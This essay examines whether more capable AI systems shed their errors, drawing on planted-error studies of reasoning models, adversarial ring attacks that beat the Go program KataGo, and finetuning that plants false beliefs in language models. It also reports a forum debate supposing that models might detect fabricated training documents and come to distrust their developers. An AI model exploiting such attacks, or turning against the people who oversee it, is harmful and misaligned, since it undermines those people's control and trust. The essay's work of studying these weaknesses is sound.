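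Models can recover from an error without stating the correction, so a chain of thought can be a poor record of correction. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of models from the R1 family. On school mathematics, these models gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning in 55 to 78 per cent of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly went back and recovered from 43 per cent of the planted errors in school mathematics and 82 per cent in a harder set.

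Open self-criticism isn't good evidence of correction either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge writers' ages from their writing and then explain their judgments. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words like "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six.

Finding an error may not be enough for a language model to correct it. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues found that models were good at fixing mistakes once someone pointed them out. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also identifies noticing errors as the main difficulty for four small models without special reasoning training, but those models solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even when they had the error's location.

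Most of these experiments use small or older models. To plant an error in a model's own reply, a researcher needs control over its output that most companies don't offer. The results may therefore underestimate how well the strongest models of 2026 correct themselves.

### A trained habit that depends on competence

To correct its own reasoning, a model must both recheck it and have enough knowledge to recognise the mistake. Rechecking is largely a trained behaviour. Tsui taught it to Llama with a few thousand examples, and Qwen's users can turn it on and off.

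Recognising a mistake is part of ordinary competence. On the harder mathematics, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38 per cent of the errors in users' messages, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 88 per cent. A habit of saying "wait" would not have made up that difference. The small models that caught few of their own natural errors probably lacked the knowledge as well as the habit.

Reinforcement learning develops error correction along with general intelligence, because a model that rechecks its work solves more problems and earns more reward. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers who train for competence will get error correction too. But it rewards only corrections that improve answers on the training problems. Qwen3-32B had this kind of training and still kept most of the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted in it, however long it reasoned.

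## Do specific errors disappear as systems become more capable?

Qwen3-32B may have kept its planted beliefs because it couldn't reason well enough to find them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a flat-Earth belief to fail as a system gets better at thinking, so they could say that a stronger model would have done better. One test is to look at programs that already far surpass people at some task. Researchers have studied such programs most closely in the board game Go, where the best ones had a weakness that novices can easily learn to avoid.

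### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

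Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game, but a simple rule about passing stopped this. The next version exploited a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

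The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by learning where KataGo goes wrong, although it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several more leading programs.

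More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. The search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it tends to repeat the network's mistake until it goes deep enough to reach the capture.

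KataGo's weakness did not simply fade as it trained. The attack that beat the strongest network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. An attack designed for that early network worked poorly on the later ones. KataGo seems to have lost one weakness and developed another, though an early network might also resist an attack because it plays too differently to reach the positions the attack relies on.

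### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the trap was already under way. A version trained this way won all 50 games against the original adversary while using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

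In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest with two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. One of KataGo's developers suspected that this made it judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which any part of the board can directly affect any other.

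Each of these versions faced an adversary trained or adapted to beat it:

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
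| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo rarely lost to them. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo, beat it in 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move, but in only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096.

Most of the successful new attacks again used rings. The rings differed in size or in the stones inside them, but a human player would find them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo learned to deal with each ring it encountered without learning what the rings had in common. An exception was an attack that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

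Since the transformer program was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues now suspect that training by self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side ever tries to capture the ring. The program would then fail at the first step of correction, which is encountering the error's consequences. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo was exposed to many captured rings through the defences and still generalised too narrowly from them.

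These tests ended in 2024, and later versions may resist attacks better. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough set of attacks might work. Their nine rounds were slow mainly because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

### Is a misjudged position a false belief?

KataGo's estimate of its chances works much like a belief. The program estimates that it is winning, uses that estimate in its search, and plays elsewhere on the board while its ring of stones is in danger. The error comes from a faulty way of judging a certain kind of shape rather than from a single false statement, so it is more like the Müller-Lyer illusion than a chess player's mistake about castling. A person can check the illusion's lines with a ruler, but KataGo can correct the network's judgment only through search, which depends on the same network.

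In some games the estimate also swung wildly between moves before settling on certain defeat. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief include coherence, so these swings count against calling the estimate a belief.

It is even less clear that results from KataGo apply to general intelligence. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a program that can only play Go has very little general intelligence, however well it plays. KataGo can't read a Go book or ask a stronger player what went wrong. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it can lose to the same trick the next day. It also lacks the general-purpose reasoning that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on.

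The Go results refute the simpler idea that enough skill at a task removes every serious error in it. Wang and colleagues chose Go partly because such errors seemed hard to find there. KataGo was far better than people, and it had trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win.

### Larger models learn false claims more easily

For language models, size is a rough guide to capability. Slocum and colleagues planted six of their false claims in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. On open-ended questions, larger models agreed with the claims about as often as smaller ones, since the rates were already close to the maximum. Larger models agreed with the claims more often than smaller ones on multiple-choice questions and when shown full descriptions of the true and false worlds.

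The researchers also finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable family they tried. OpenAI didn't offer training on plain documents, so the researchers used invented conversations in which an assistant treated the claims as true. Planting the claims worked best on the largest model in the family.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the same small amount of finetuning, which would help them learn true claims as well as false ones. Among the openly available models, the 70-billion-weight Llama showed the strongest belief, but the researchers had developed their method on it. Some Gemma and Qwen models scored about 20 per cent lower on the two harder tests. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a small recent model may reason better than a large old one. Knowing about the technique didn't protect models, but Slocum and colleagues call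 its effect on more capable future models uncertain.

The flat-Earth prediction can still be right despite these results, because it is about a system that keeps meeting evidence against its belief. Slocum's models learned the false claim at the end of their training and then answered questions. They couldn't measure shadows or visit a bakery, and nothing they worked out in a conversation changed their weights. A larger model learned the claim more thoroughly but had no better chance to unlearn it.

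A quick student learns a bad textbook's mistakes sooner than a slow one, but is also more likely to catch them in the laboratory. The experiments with language models tested only learning from a flawed source. If the prediction that errors disappear with greater capability survives these experiments, it must depend on more than intelligence. The system must also be able to investigate and to keep what it finds, and developers can withhold either ability.

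### Spotting a fabricated document

A sufficiently capable model might avoid learning planted claims by recognising the documents as fabricated. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post that its author calls speculative, makes this argument about the synthetic stories of well-behaved AI that some researchers add to a model's original training text. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, and nothing else in the training text refers to these stories. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to trust some sources more than others. The post's author therefore expects capable models to treat fabricated documents differently from real ones, and fears that the models may come to distrust the developers who wrote the fabricated ones.

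One reader replied that Slocum and colleagues had found that a document's apparent source had almost no effect on belief in its claims. Belief didn't change when they replaced the invented experts and institutions in their documents with real ones or removed them. The reader also saw no need for deception, since developers could tell the model that the stories were synthetic. The post's author answered that Llama already represents the least plausible planted claims differently from real knowledge. A larger model with a firmer picture of the world might represent more claims that way. The author added that results from Slocum's documents, which came to about 20 million tokens, might not carry over to the 11 billion tokens of synthetic stories.

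Another reader doubted that recognition would come at the right time. The model would have to understand its situation while still learning from the documents, or recall them in detail later. By then it would probably have trained on many other synthetic texts, and it would have no obvious reason to suspect these in particular.

Slocum and colleagues have evidence that a model can recognise a document as artificial and still learn its claims. They had the original Llama model rate how artificial their documents looked. On most topics it rated them as highly artificial, often nearly as much so as documents that carried an explicit warning, but it still learned the claims when trained on them. The trained models then rated documents about the claim they had learned as more realistic than the original model had, so learning the claim had weakened one of the clues that it was planted. In some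 cases they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations that began with a notice that certain facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model didn't hold the false beliefs. The researchers think it had learned the claims as part of a role. If a more capable model recognized fabricated documents and treated them as fiction without any such instruction, planting false beliefs would fail, but nobody has shown that this happens.

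Even then, style would reveal only who wrote a document. Developers can also use synthetic documents to teach facts, so a model that rejected them all would lose true beliefs along with false ones.

### Seven hundred manuscripts and a sign error

The strongest systems of 2026 work on problems whose answers people struggle to check. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

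Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

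OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 preprints within a day. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that included repairing proofs and correcting statements. These 17 papers, a little over 2 per cent of the total, do not establish the error rate, because some revisions only clarified an assumption or updated a citation, and nobody can check hundreds of research papers in a day.

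Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspected more errors would turn up. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some could contain serious errors. In late November, Infobae was still reporting three withdrawals, and corrections to other papers whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. The low count could mean most of the work is sound, or that few people have managed to read it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

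The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, about the results, and it called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence, because a model that can't follow a proof may wrongly reject it.

The model made the sign error and built on it in two more papers. Accounts differ on who found it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

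This is a different kind of failure from KataGo's. A wrong sign is a slip, and there is no evidence of a lasting false belief behind it. Human mathematicians make such slips too and depend on colleagues to catch them. The case shows that a system can apparently solve problems that defeated experts and still be unable to guarantee that its work is correct by rereading it.

Lean helps because it doesn't share the model's weaknesses, whereas KataGo's search relies on the same network it is checking. But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes Lean's limits. A proof may rest on added assumptions or contain a gap marked for later. Someone also has to translate the original conjecture into Lean, and Lean can't check whether the translation is faithful, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

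Checking a result can take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. A system that can write its own proofs in Lean can test its reasoning with an external proof checker.

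### What would far more capable systems get wrong?

*Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, an online resource for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It dismisses as Hollywood logic the idea that a superintelligence must lack creativity or be unable to understand love. This doesn't rule out every flaw, but combined with the flat-Earth argument, it implies that a specific error is unlikely to last if it keeps causing trouble for a system that can investigate it.

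The opposing view is that better systems take on harder problems and make new mistakes on them. Suppose a system gets one step in 100 wrong and attempts problems that take ten steps. About 10 per cent of its solutions will contain an error. If the system improves to one wrong step in 1,000 but moves on to problems that take 100 steps, about 10 per cent of its solutions will still contain an error. Deutsch, too, would expect mistakes to continue indefinitely, though he thinks we can go on correcting them.

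These views could both be true. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a given false belief should be harder to find in each more capable generation of systems, and false beliefs that affect many predictions should disappear first. If harder problems bring new mistakes, a researcher who tested each generation at the limit of its ability would keep finding errors, but mostly new ones. The mathematics release fits both views. Its model had presumably stopped making the arithmetic mistakes of earlier models, but it got a sign wrong in research that those models couldn't have attempted.

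The two sides disagree more directly about whether an opponent who searches for a lasting flaw could find one. Wang and colleagues, and later Tseng and colleagues, conclude from Go that higher average performance doesn't by itself prevent disastrous failures. They expect reliability to be even harder to achieve in less tidy settings. On their view, new adversaries should keep beating more capable systems unless developers work specifically on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares should expect usable flaws to become harder to find until no human opponent could find one.

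The evidence from Go is mixed so far. Attacks took more resources and worked less well against deep search, but for two years researchers kept finding new rings. KataGo couldn't respond until its developers retrained it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a future Go program might update itself while an opponent is still learning to exploit it, much as a person who lost to a ring would watch for one in the next game.
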